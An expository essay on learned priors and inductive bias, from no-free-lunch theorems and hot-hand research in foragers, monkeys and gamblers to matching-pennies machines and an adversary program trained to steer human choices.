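# When Learned Assumptions Fail: Priors That Fit Natural Data but Not Markets, Attackers or Engineered Inputs

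## What a prior is and when it fits its environment

In psychology and computer science, a learner is anything that uses past cases to deal with new ones. A monkey looking for fruit is a learner, and so is a neural network, a program with many numbers (its weights) that training adjusts until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Past cases alone never determine what to expect next, so every learner also relies on assumptions. These usually suit the surroundings where the learner acquired them but may suit others badly. They can fail completely when someone who knows about them chooses what the learner will face.

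Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether today's will be tasty. If the first three were tasty, the rule "the oatmeal is always tasty" fits the record, but so do "tasty until the box runs out" and "three good mornings, then three bad ones". These rules make different predictions about the fourth bowl or a later one. A fourth good bowl would eliminate the last rule, but "four good mornings, then four bad ones" would still fit. However long the record grows, some rules that fit all of it will make different predictions about the next bowl, so the person has to choose among them on some ground other than the record.

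A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees the evidence at hand. Some priors are explicit probabilities, such as a doctor's estimate of how common a disease is before any test results arrive. Others are implicit in how the learner learns. The related term inductive bias covers whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit its data equally well. "Bias" does not imply prejudice here. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the many senses of the word, traces this one to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who meant any basis for the choice "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances". According to the review, at least one of the generalizations that fit the data gets every new case wrong, so a learner needs some bias but can easily have a bad one.

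A neural network can have a prior that nobody wrote down. A network with more weights than training examples can match those examples exactly under infinitely many settings of the weights, but these settings give different answers on other inputs. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which setting training reaches depends on design decisions: the network's layout, the method that adjusts the weights, the scale of their random starting values and when training stops. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measure such a prior. They set a network's weights at random many times and record which function, meaning which complete assignment of answers to inputs, the network computes each time. A function's prior probability is the fraction of these draws in which it appears.

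How well a prior works also depends on the environment, which can be described in terms of clumpiness and autocorrelation. Data are clumpy when similar events cluster in space or time, so that finding one makes another nearby more likely. Berries are clumpy because a bush with one ripe berry usually has more. Autocorrelation, written r, measures how closely each item in a sequence resembles the one before it. It is positive for streaks, zero for independent events such as spins of a fair roulette wheel, and negative for alternation, as when a geyser erupts and then goes quiet on a schedule. For two equally common outcomes, *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events* (Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd, 2011) gives the formula r = −2(p − 0.5), where p is the chance that the next outcome differs from the last. One of the paper's sample sequences at r = 0.6 opens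 with seven X's followed by eight O's, while its sample at r = −0.6 never shows the same symbol more than twice in a row.

### No free lunch

The oatmeal example also proves a well-known result. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty. A prediction rule must give a guess for each record it might face, including the empty record on the first morning, so there are 128 possible rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that each rule is right on all three mornings in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other. It makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is right half the time, including the rule that expects good oatmeal to turn bad. This is because, whatever has happened so far, half of the histories that begin that way continue with a tasty bowl and half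 do not.

*A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) shows that the same holds for yes/no sequences of any length and for rules that flip coins. It also presents a converse, which Thomas Cover found in 1965. A designer can choose a tolerable error rate for every possible sequence of n outcomes. If these rates average one half, and changing a single outcome never moves the rate by more than 1/n, then some prediction rule achieves exactly those rates. The total error across all sequences is fixed, but a designer can use a prior to shift errors away from the sequences that matter and onto others that will probably never come up.

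*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) established results of this kind for machine learning, known as no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged over all possible worlds. Cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data, testing several methods on it and keeping the best, therefore does no better on that average than keeping the worst.

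Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every history equal weight, as the No Free Lunch theorems do, amounts to assuming a universe in which the past carries no information about the future. It is unsurprising that all learners tie in such a universe. Wolpert himself does not claim that the world is like that. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the equal weighting as a tool for proofs. It shows that a search method's performance depends on how closely two lists of numbers align, one describing the method and the other giving the probability of each problem it might meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that needs no equal weighting. They say that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This claim is safer to build on, and it is enough reason to look for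 a learner that fits its environment.

A general preference for simple patterns can help a learner on many kinds of data, and a closer match to the particular data can help it further. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all the datasets in the no-free-lunch average are patternless, while real ones have a great deal of structure and share much of it. A single learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well on many problems that look unrelated. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, find that closer tailoring still helps. They trained more than 6,000 small language models, programs that learn to predict text. In some, they replaced the activation functions, the simple curves through which a network passes its intermediate values, with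 curves tuned on one dataset. They then trained new models with the same curves on other datasets. Tuned curves helped on all seven datasets when the tuning and the training used the same one. Curves tuned on mathematics made models worse than standard ones at natural language and code, but curves tuned on language did about as well as standard ones on mathematics. Just 128 numbers accounted for the difference. The models were tiny by current standards, at 40 to 120 million weights, so the gains might shrink in larger ones.

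### A forager who expects repeats

Consider a forager who walks from bush to bush and always predicts that the last outcome will repeat: fruit after fruit, nothing after nothing. Half of all bushes bear fruit. The prediction is right whenever the outcome stays the same, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the formula for r turns this into

accuracy = (1 + r)/2.

In a clumpy wood with r = 0.4, the forager is right 70% of the time, and at r = 0, 50% of the time. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that every strategy scores at chance on a truly random sequence, so expecting streaks there, as people tend to do, doesn't reduce accuracy. It does reduce accuracy when outcomes tend to alternate. At r = −0.4, the forager is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance.

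Suppose an opponent who knows the rule decides, before each visit, whether the next bush will hold fruit. If the opponent reverses the last outcome every time, the forager's accuracy is 0%. The formula gives the same answer, since a sequence that always alternates has r = −1. But r doesn't show whether the sequence will change when the forager's rule does. If a natural process produced the sequence, a forager who noticed the alternation could start predicting a change and be right every time. Against the opponent, the new rule would work only until the opponent noticed it, and accuracy would then fall back to zero.

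Most learners face a mixture of environments. Suppose that a share q of the rounds comes from the clumpy wood at r = 0.4 and the opponent sets the rest, in stretches long enough that the switches between them don't matter. The forager is right in 70% of the clumpy rounds and none of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.7q. Guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, so the rule beats guessing only if q > 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold would be far lower if the other rounds were less hostile.

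| What sets the other rounds | Accuracy in those rounds | Share of clumpy rounds needed to beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A random process (r = 0) | 50% | Any share above zero |
| A natural alternating process (r = −0.4) | 30% | More than 1/2 |
| An opponent who knows the rule | 0% | More than 5/7 |

For any positive r, the threshold against the opponent is 1/(1 + r). Stronger clumping lowers it, but even a wood where streaks practically never ended would have to supply more than half of the rounds. The calculation weights every round equally, which understates the threshold when the opponent can choose the moment, because it will choose rounds where a mistake does more harm. If the opponent's rounds carry double stakes, the threshold rises from 5/7 to 5/6.

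### Four kinds of environment

The forager has now met three kinds of environment. In a natural environment, outcomes depend on soil, weather, habit or physics, regardless of what anyone predicts. They may come in streaks or alternate, and a learner that finds the pattern can keep using it. In a random environment, there is no pattern to find. In an adversarial environment, someone deliberately chooses situations that the learner handles badly.

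The fourth kind of environment, the competitive, lies between the natural and the adversarial. Suppose other foragers also know that berries clump. Each of them hurries from a full bush to its neighbours, so a forager who expects a streak finds the next bush bare. The others want fruit and aren't trying to cause prediction errors, but the pattern still weakens as more of them use it. Financial markets and many games work this way, and a competitor there may become an adversary after learning how a particular rival predicts.

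Designing an environment around a known habit can be benign. Todd and Gigerenzer report in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that in the early 2000s, 28% of Americans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of French people. They attribute the gap to a rule that people in both countries seem to follow, sticking with the default. French law made donation the default, while most American states did not. They add that traffic planners can write right-of-way rules to match how drivers decide. Someone who wanted people to choose badly could use the same knowledge of how they choose.

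Machine-learning researchers call such changes of surroundings distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A shift is natural when nobody designed it to make the system fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A shift is adversarial when someone chooses inputs because the system handles them badly. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes such departures from the training data as "not incidental but designed".

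That paper lists adversarial shift alongside three other forms: a change in the inputs, a change in how common each answer is, and a change in which answer goes with which input, called concept drift. These categories can overlap, because adversarial shift is defined by who caused the change and the others by what changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that attackers may cause concept drift on purpose to get past a spam or fraud filter. Such a change is both concept drift and adversarial. A security camera's software may receive identical dark pictures whether the sun has set or a burglar has cut the lights. The cause matters once the owner has retrained the software for darkness, because a burglar can then look for another weakness, while the sun will set as before.

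The no-free-lunch theorems concern a learner whose prior never suited its problem. Both sorts of shift are different, as Goldblum and colleagues also point out, because a system may have learned its original problem very well and start to fail only when the problem changes.

### Where priors come from

Evolution supplied some priors. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that babies seem to be born with one bias toward picking out and following objects and another toward seeing causes. Todd and Gigerenzer think that brains have probably been evolving longest in response to patterns in the physical world, such as the visual cues that show which of two things is nearer. Roulette wheels and stock exchanges are far too recent to have shaped such priors.

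Engineers put other priors into a system's architecture, the fixed plan of how its parts connect. Convolutional networks, designed for images, apply the same small filter at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape stays the same when it moves. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that plainer networks without these assumptions need more pictures to learn to sort images.

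A third set of priors comes from earlier training data. The weights a network has learned from one body of data favour some conclusions over others when it is trained on the next task. Bencomo and colleagues cite a case in which a network needed about 20,000 examples to learn a new linguistic rule from random starting weights. The same architecture needed only 100 after meta-learning, a procedure that trains on many small tasks to find starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. They then compared four architectures across 430 meta-trained models. In one task, a network saw five labelled objects and had to infer the concept behind the labels. From random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps was between 63.5% and 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on how the experimenters presented the objects. From meta-learned weights, it was between 82.3% and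 85.8% after a single step. Meta-learning largely evened out the differences between architectures, but all four failed badly on tasks far from those they had been trained on.

The boundary between design and data is not always sharp. The curves that Teney and colleagues transferred between models came from data, but they were part of the new models' architecture. A prior's origin still affects what can be done about a misfit. People can learn to override an inborn expectation, but they still have it. An engineer can replace an architecture, and a developer can retrain on other data, but only if they have noticed which assumption is at fault. *Exactness at Inference* stresses that this is difficult because a network's prior is spread over many design choices, with no single object to inspect, whereas a stated assumption can be read and disputed.

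Ecological rationality, a psychological theory of good judgement, holds that a decision rule is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where someone uses it. Todd and Gigerenzer illustrate this with Herbert Simon's image of mind and world as the two blades of a pair of scissors, where studying one blade will not explain how the scissors cut. How far the theory excuses a rule that fails is disputed. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), who work within this tradition, write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that one of its challenges is the question of whether simple rules also succeed against competitors.

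## Expecting streaks: foragers, monkeys and gamblers

People in experiments tend to predict that the last outcome will repeat, even when the outcomes are random. Psychologists call this the hot-hand effect, after basketball fans' belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Andreas Wilke, a psychologist, and H. Clark Barrett, an anthropologist, proposed in 2009 that the tendency is an evolved default. They argued that food came in clumps for most of human history, so people who looked for more where they had just found some would have eaten better. The New York Times (2014) reported Wilke's view that ancestors who had searched a place and found nothing could likewise predict that another search there would fail.

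### Evidence for a default

Wilke and Barrett tested the idea with a computer game, described in Science News' *In the Zone*. Players looked for fruit trees in a forest, or for modern resources such as parking spaces, and decided in each of 100 trials whether to stay or move on. The players were American undergraduates and Shuar villagers from Ecuador, who live partly by hunting and growing crops. The program placed everything at random, so no strategy could beat chance. Both groups still behaved as if finds came in streaks, and Scheibehenne and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for natural resources. The only exception was that the American students did not expect streaks in coin tosses, though the Shuar did.

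All the sequences were random, so the students must have been responding to what they thought was producing the events. Wilke and Barrett propose that long experience with coins had partly erased the default. If so, people expect clumps at first but can learn not to expect them from a particular device.

The hypothesis also requires that resources really are clumpy, which researchers can check without prediction experiments. In a survey published in 2018, Wilke and others recorded the positions of 15 kinds of resource, including café seats, occupied parking spots, geese, cows, forest and water. They divided each scene into zones and compared how often neighbouring zones matched with how often they would match by chance. Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues (2025) report in *Hot hand thinking in children* that natural resources and many human-made ones were clumped, while random arrangements were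 much less common and evenly spread ones were very rare. Present-day resources are only indirect evidence about the environments in which the human mind evolved, and Scheibehenne and colleagues call for more study of those environments. Wilke, Minich and colleagues (2015) note an exception in *A Game of Hide and Seek*, which is that an agent protecting resources from theft may spread them out.

If foraging produced the default expectation of streaks, other primates that live on patchy food should have it too. Blanchard, Wilke and Hayden (2014), in *Hot-hand bias in rhesus monkeys*, tested this with macaques and found that they also treat independent events as if they came in streaks. This would fit the hypothesis whether humans and macaques inherited the tendency from a common ancestor or acquired it separately because both foraged for clumped food.

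A default should also appear early in life. Wilke and colleagues gave three tablet games to 346 children aged 3 to 10, in northern New York State and Berlin, and to 85 American students. In the first game, a rabbit moved along a path of 40 spots. The children heard that half the spots hid a carrot, and they guessed at each one whether it did. The researchers calculated from these guesses how often each child expected the next spot to differ from the last. A score of 0.5 means the child expected neither streaks nor alternation, and a lower score means the child expected streaks. The children averaged 0.44. Those aged five to seven expected streaks most, with scores of about 0.40, while the eight- to ten-year-olds were close to 0.5 and the students averaged 0.52.

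An inborn default that fades with schooling would be strongest in the youngest children, but the three-year-olds scored 0.47. That is close to the 0.5 expected from pure guessing, so they may have guessed more haphazardly.

In the second game, the children tapped the screen to show where 50 raindrops would land on a playground. On the researchers' scale, anything below −1.96 counts as clumped. The children averaged −5.33, with the youngest making the tightest clusters, and no child spread the drops more evenly than chance would. The students, who had shown no expectation of streaks on the carrot path, averaged −2.64. Wilke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the age difference may be physical. A small child who taps quickly without moving their hand far will make a cluster regardless of where they expect the rain to fall.

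In the third game, the children and students arranged two things on a tree: apples, which were supposed to grow near the sun, and birds' nests, which were supposed to be far apart. Nearly half of the children's apple arrangements were measurably clumped, but very few of their nest arrangements were measurably spread out, so children seem to grasp clumping before spreading out. Only 63% of the children made their apples more clumped than their nests, compared with 87% of the students.

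### Two slot machines

Expecting streaks does not reduce accuracy on a random sequence, so random sequences cannot be used to test whether people would keep expecting streaks if it made them less accurate. Scheibehenne and colleagues therefore let people choose which sequence to predict. They showed 238 students at Indiana University two simulated slot machines side by side, each of which produced two symbols equally often. One machine was random. The other was streaky for some students and alternating for others, with an autocorrelation (r) between −0.6 and 0.6. Each student made 250 predictions and won a token for each correct one. The first 42 were compulsory practice on both machines, and for the remaining 208 the student could choose either machine.

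The experimenters told the students that one machine had a faulty random generator, that the fault could produce either streaks or alternation, and that a player could exploit either pattern. The last 21 symbols from each machine stayed on the screen. With this help, a learner with no preference between patterns should have ended up on the faulty machine in every condition.

The students made 70.1% of their choices on the patterned machine when the pattern was streaky, but only 47.3% when it alternated. At r = −0.4, a student who always predicted a change on the alternating machine would have been right about 146 times in 208. The students in that condition were right 51.9% of the time, or about 108 times, barely better than chance. The stakes were small, since only the two best players in the experiment won money ($50 each), but picking the better machine took no more effort.

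Practice did not help everyone. At r = −0.2 and r = −0.4, students chose the alternating machine less and less as the rounds went on. A calculation from the published averages suggests a reason. Call s the share of a student's predictions on the patterned machine that suit its pattern, meaning a repeat if it is streaky and a change if it alternates. Such predictions are right with probability (1 + |r|)/2 and the others with probability (1 − |r|)/2, so the student's accuracy on that machine should be

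accuracy = 1/2 + |r|(s − 1/2).

| Pattern (r) | Choices on the patterned machine | Predictions there that suit the pattern (s) | Accuracy this implies | Choices of that machine over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88.7% | 87.7% | 72.6% | Rising |
| 0.4 | 73.5% | 74.8% | 59.9% | Rising |
| 0.2 | 56.1% | 55.3% | 51.1% | Flat |
| −0.2 | 42.4% | 38.9% | 47.8% | Falling |
| −0.4 | 44.7% | 48.8% | 49.5% | Falling |
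| −0.6 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 56.6% | Rising |

Students drifted away from the patterned machine in the two conditions where their predictions would have been right less than 50% of the time, the rate on the random machine. They moved toward it in the conditions where it paid clearly better. They may have learned which machine paid better for the way they predicted, without learning to predict differently. This can only be part of the explanation, because at r = −0.4 the shortfall is half a percentage point, too small to notice in 208 rounds.

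On the random machine, 60.8% of predictions followed a win-stay/lose-shift rule, which means predicting the same symbol after a success and switching after a failure. With two symbols, this is the same as predicting that the last outcome will repeat. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that this behavior may have nothing to do with clumps. Many animals repeat an action that has just brought a reward, which psychologists call the law of effect, and an animal that learned this way would look as if it expected streaks. The same could be true of the macaques. But a habit of repeating rewarded actions would apply to coins as much as to fruit, and the American students in Wilke and Barrett's game treated coins and fruit differently.

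### What the expectation costs

Scheibehenne and colleagues defend the default partly on the ground that it does no harm in a random world. Expecting streaks doesn't reduce accuracy when outcomes are independent and equally common, but it does when one outcome is more common. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, independently of the day before. Someone who always predicts rain is right 70% of the time, but someone who predicts a repeat of the previous day is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The defence also assumes that there is no other pattern to find, which was not true of the slot machines. Scheibehenne and colleagues themselves write that expecting the wrong pattern "can be disastrous".

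A false belief in streaks can also increase people's losses by encouraging them to bet more. On a roulette wheel with one zero, a bet on red wins in 18 spins out of 37, so a player loses an average of 2.7 cents on every dollar, whatever the player believes. A player who thinks that a run of reds has raised the chance of another to 55% expects to gain 10 cents on the dollar and so has a reason to bet more, which increases the total expected loss. *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers* (Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues, 2014) collects evidence of such behaviour: roulette players often bet on more numbers after a win than after a loss, lottery winners tend to take small prizes as more tickets, and shops that have just sold a winning ticket sell more of them.

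In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether habitual gamblers expect streaks more than other people do. They recruited 92 visitors to a casino in northern New York State, about half of whom had signs of a gambling problem, and 72 local people of similar age and education. Everyone made 229 free choices between the two slot machines, one random and one alternating (r = −0.4). With all participants included, there was no clear difference between the groups; chance alone would produce one as large about 18% of the time (p = 0.185). The researchers then excluded 21 people who had used only one machine after practice. The remaining gamblers chose the random machine 123 times on average and the alternating one 106 times, a preference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The remaining local people had no reliable preference (112 and 117). The difference between the groups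 still missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.064).

This is weak evidence that gamblers differ from other people. The researchers made the exclusion only after looking at the data. Gamblers also chose much as ordinary students did, picking the alternating machine 46% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the Indiana students in the same condition, so the comparison group was the unusual one. People who gambled more often did choose the alternating machine less, but the correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. The study better supports the view that most people share the tendency than the view that it explains who becomes a problem gambler.

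### The basketball study that went wrong

In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the hot hand, the idea that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. They had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each, from distances at which they would hit about half. The players scored on 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was small enough to be chance, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

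Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy* that this way of measuring streaks is biased against finding them. Their simplest example uses three flips of a fair coin. Someone records every flip that comes straight after heads, then calculates the share of those flips that are heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
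| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Across all the sequences, eight flips follow heads and four of them are heads, as expected from a fair coin. But the average of the six shares is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6, or 5/12. The average is lower because three of the four heads are in the two sequences that contribute two flips each, and it gives those sequences the same weight as sequences that contribute only one.

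The basketball researchers had averaged shares across players in the same way. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring, taking 100 shots, should appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A difference of zero would therefore be evidence of a hot hand. When they corrected each player's figure for this bias, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13. It was positive for 19 of the 25 players who had taken shots both after three hits and after three misses. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA's 2015–16 season was 12 points better than the median one. In other shooting studies, the corrected differences ranged from 4 to 18 points.

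Basketball fans, then, expect streaks in an environment that has them, which the ecological view would call a good fit. Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledge that fans may still exaggerate the effect or see it when it is absent. The correction does not affect the slot-machine or carrot-path experiments, because the experimenters controlled those sequences and did not have to estimate whether they were random.

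### The opposite error

People also expect streaks to end. A roulette player who sees several blacks in a row may bet on red because it seems due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. When psychologists ask people to invent a random series of coin tosses, the series switches between heads and tails about 60% of the time.

The two errors can come from one belief. Wilke and colleagues' paper on children describes an experiment by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold in which people rated grids of filled and empty squares as most random when neighbouring squares differed 60–65% of the time. Someone with this idea of randomness will expect too many changes from a coin and will find the runs in a truly random sequence suspiciously long. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that this happened with their slot machines. The machine at r = −0.2 changed symbols 60% of the time, so it may have looked random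 to the students while the random machine looked streaky.

The belief could also survive long experience. In *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies*, an earlier version of their paper, Miller and Sanjurjo (2016) imagine someone who watches many short sequences and gives each the same weight. That person would find, as in the table above, that heads follows heads less than half the time. The false belief would disappear only if the person gave more weight to sequences with more flips to count.

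Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that expecting change may not be a mistake in reasoning at all. Dorst imagines learners who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but don't know what kind of process they are watching. It might be steady, like a fair coin. It might be switchy, so that a change becomes more likely as a run grows, as when someone deals red and black cards from a pack without putting them back. Or it might be sticky, so that a run makes its own continuation more likely. If c is how far the switchy and sticky processes have moved from 50% at a given point in a run, the learner's probability that the run will continue is

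0.5 + c × (probability of sticky − probability of switchy).

A learner who thinks a switchy process is more likely than a sticky one will therefore expect change. In Dorst's example, a learner assigns a probability of 40% to switchy, 40% to steady and 20% to sticky. After three identical outcomes, c is 0.24, so the learner puts the probability of a fourth at about 45%.

Learners who start with no preference come to favour the switchy hypothesis even when the process is steady, and three outcomes are enough to show why. Dorst's simplest switchy process changes with probability 0.6 after a streak of one and 0.7 after a streak of two or more. His simplest sticky process repeats with the same probabilities. Each pattern in the table stands for two sequences, such as HHT and TTH.

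| Pattern | Probability if switchy | If steady | If sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alike | 12% | 25% | 42% |
| Two alike, then a change | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| A change, then two alike | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| Two changes | 36% | 25% | 16% |

After three outcomes from a steady process, half of the learners have seen a pattern that favours switchy over sticky, and so lean toward expecting change, while only a quarter have seen one that favours sticky. That quarter gets stronger evidence, however: three alike favours sticky by 3.5 to 1, while the other two informative patterns favour switchy by about 1.6 to 1 and 2.25 to 1. Dorst writes that learners get more evidence against sticky than against switchy, but this needs qualifying for learners who remember everything. A steady process is as likely to repeat as to change at every step, so the logarithm of the odds between the two hypotheses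 stays at zero on average. The average probabilities still favour switchy, by 33.6% to 33.0% after three outcomes, and in Dorst's simulations the imbalance grows with more data.

The effect would hardly matter if learners had perfect memory. After 150 outcomes, the simulated learners are about 95% sure that the process is steady, and they give a run of three a 49% chance of continuing. Forgetting makes the effect larger and more lasting. A learner who has seen 1,000 tosses but remembers only the number of heads in each batch of 50 gives a run of three a 45.8% chance of continuing. Long runs reverse the expectation because they are evidence of stickiness. Learners who have seen 50 outcomes give a run of three a 47.7% chance of continuing and a run of eight a 61.8% chance. People in experiments show the same reversal, and it comes after shorter runs for company earnings than for coins. Dorst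 shows that the model roughly reproduces these patterns and leaves fitting it to the data for later work.

The argument depends on the learners' starting assumption that switchy, steady and sticky processes are equally common. If they really were, the learners' forecasts would be well calibrated across all three kinds together, and would look biased only when tested on steady processes alone. The assumption is reasonable for parking spaces or moods, but less convincing for coins. Dorst replies that a tossed coin lands on the side that started face up about 51% of the time, so nobody can rule out some dependence without checking. But a one-point bias does little to justify the processes in Dorst's main simulations, where the chance of changing or repeating reaches 90% after a run of five.

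### Can a theory that fits both errors be wrong?

Wilke and Barrett can explain why people expect streaks, and Dorst can explain why they expect change but return to expecting streaks when a run gets long. A theory that combined the two could account for almost any single prediction if its starting belief and amount of experience were chosen to fit. It could still be wrong about how expectations differ between situations and change over time.

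Dorst's account doesn't fully explain the slot machine results. Learners with no initial preference should mostly have expected change on the random machine, but 60.8% of predictions there amounted to expecting a repeat. To explain this, the account would have to assume that learners start with a bias toward sticky processes, as Wilke and Barrett propose. Researchers could measure that bias separately by asking people to predict an unfamiliar process before they see it run.

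The carrot game is more of a problem because Dorst's learners should get closer to 50% as they see more of a random process, and the six- and seven-year-olds moved further away. Their scores fell from about 0.42 in the first half of the path to about 0.36 in the second. The eight- to ten-year-olds began slightly above 0.5 and ended at about 0.44. Forgetting could slow the approach to 50% but would not obviously reverse it. The design of the game doesn't explain the drift either. Exactly half the spots held carrots, so a child who kept count had some reason to expect a change after a run, not a repeat.

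Other findings fit both accounts. Dorst cites research finding that infants expect streaks, while the gambler's fallacy appears in primary school and is most common among college students. An inherited expectation of streaks that weakens with experience would produce this order, but learning alone might too, if older people have seen more coins and dice.

Animals whose food doesn't clump would provide a harder test of the evolutionary claim. If the expectation of streaks is an adaptation to clumped food, a primate that lives on evenly spread food should expect streaks less strongly than macaques do, or expect the opposite. If it expected streaks just as strongly, the law of effect would better explain the expectation in all three species.

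## Playing against an opponent who predicts you

The forager's opponent knew the forager's rule, but the forager knew nothing about the opponent. In the children's game of matching pennies, both players try to predict each other. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both show their coins. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins agree, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p in every round and the opponent knows p. If p is 0.6, the opponent shows tails every time, and the matcher wins only 40% of rounds. Any p other than 1/2 gives the opponent a similar advantage, so only p = 1/2 guarantees the matcher half the rounds. Each choice must also be independent of the ones before it. A player who strictly alternates shows heads half the time but loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern. *Competing neural networks*,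 a study of two simple networks playing each other, points out that a deterministic learning method cannot be expected to find this strategy, because the strategy is random.

A player who randomizes evenly can't be exploited but gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits, because the game ends in a draw on average when either player does this. To win more than half the rounds, a player has to predict the opponent, and acting on those predictions makes the player predictable too.

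### Two machines from the 1950s

At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine from relays (electrically operated switches) to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents his machine as a step toward computers that adjust to a changing environment, which might be useful to a telephone company because its many customers have changing needs. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked and simulates them.

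Hagelbarger's machine played as the matcher and tracked three facts about recent plays: whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. It kept a counter, limited to between −3 and +3, for each of the eight possible combinations. After a play, it added one to the relevant counter if repeating its previous choice would have won and subtracted one if changing would have won. Because the range was narrow, a few recent plays could outweigh many older ones.

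When a situation came up again, the counter indicated whether to repeat or change. The machine always followed the counter if it had won its last two plays in that situation, followed it with three-to-one odds if it had won one of them, and chose at random if it had lost both. An opponent who always switched after losing twice with the same face would drive one counter to −3 within three occurrences, and the machine would then switch as well.

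The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. Random play would have won about 4,898, give or take 100, so luck does not explain the result. But the advantage was small, about three extra wins per 100 plays.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It defined the eight situations from the human player's side and stored only what the player had done the last two times in each. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted it again, and otherwise it chose at random. When colleagues connected the two machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. In Breazu and colleagues' simulations, it won 55.8 of the first 100 plays on average and was ahead in all ten matches after 200 plays.

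Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program that searches the whole record of play for earlier stretches resembling the latest one. After 200 plays it was ahead of both old machines in every match, with about 56% of the wins. With its longer memory, the program could exploit the rules the machines had used against people's habits.

### A program that models levels of reasoning

A later program is based on cognitive hierarchy theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, assume that a level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat the last move. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent, and so on. With only two moves, the choices start to repeat after four levels. A level-0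 matcher follows the win-stay/lose-shift rule, which also fitted most predictions on the random slot machine.

After every round, the program uses probability theory to update its estimates of which level the player is using and how likely the player is to change level after a win or a loss. Even when the estimates leave no doubt about the player's level, the program plays the best reply only about 95% of the time, to make itself harder to predict.

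Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. The order of the two programs was random, and the volunteers did not know that the programs differed. The predicting program beat 27 of the volunteers, while the random program's average score stayed close to zero.

The result shows that most of the volunteers had habits that a program could learn within 150 rounds, but it does not establish that people reason in levels. After either a win or a loss, the four levels lead to only two actions, repeating or changing. A program that only tracked how each player responded to wins and losses might have done as well.

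### An adversary trained on a model of people

A machine for matching pennies has to learn about its opponent during the game. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that did most of its learning beforehand. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in ordinary versions of a task, then trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it practise on that network many thousands of times. They then tested the adversary on new people.

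In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its aim was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. The researchers fitted the model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

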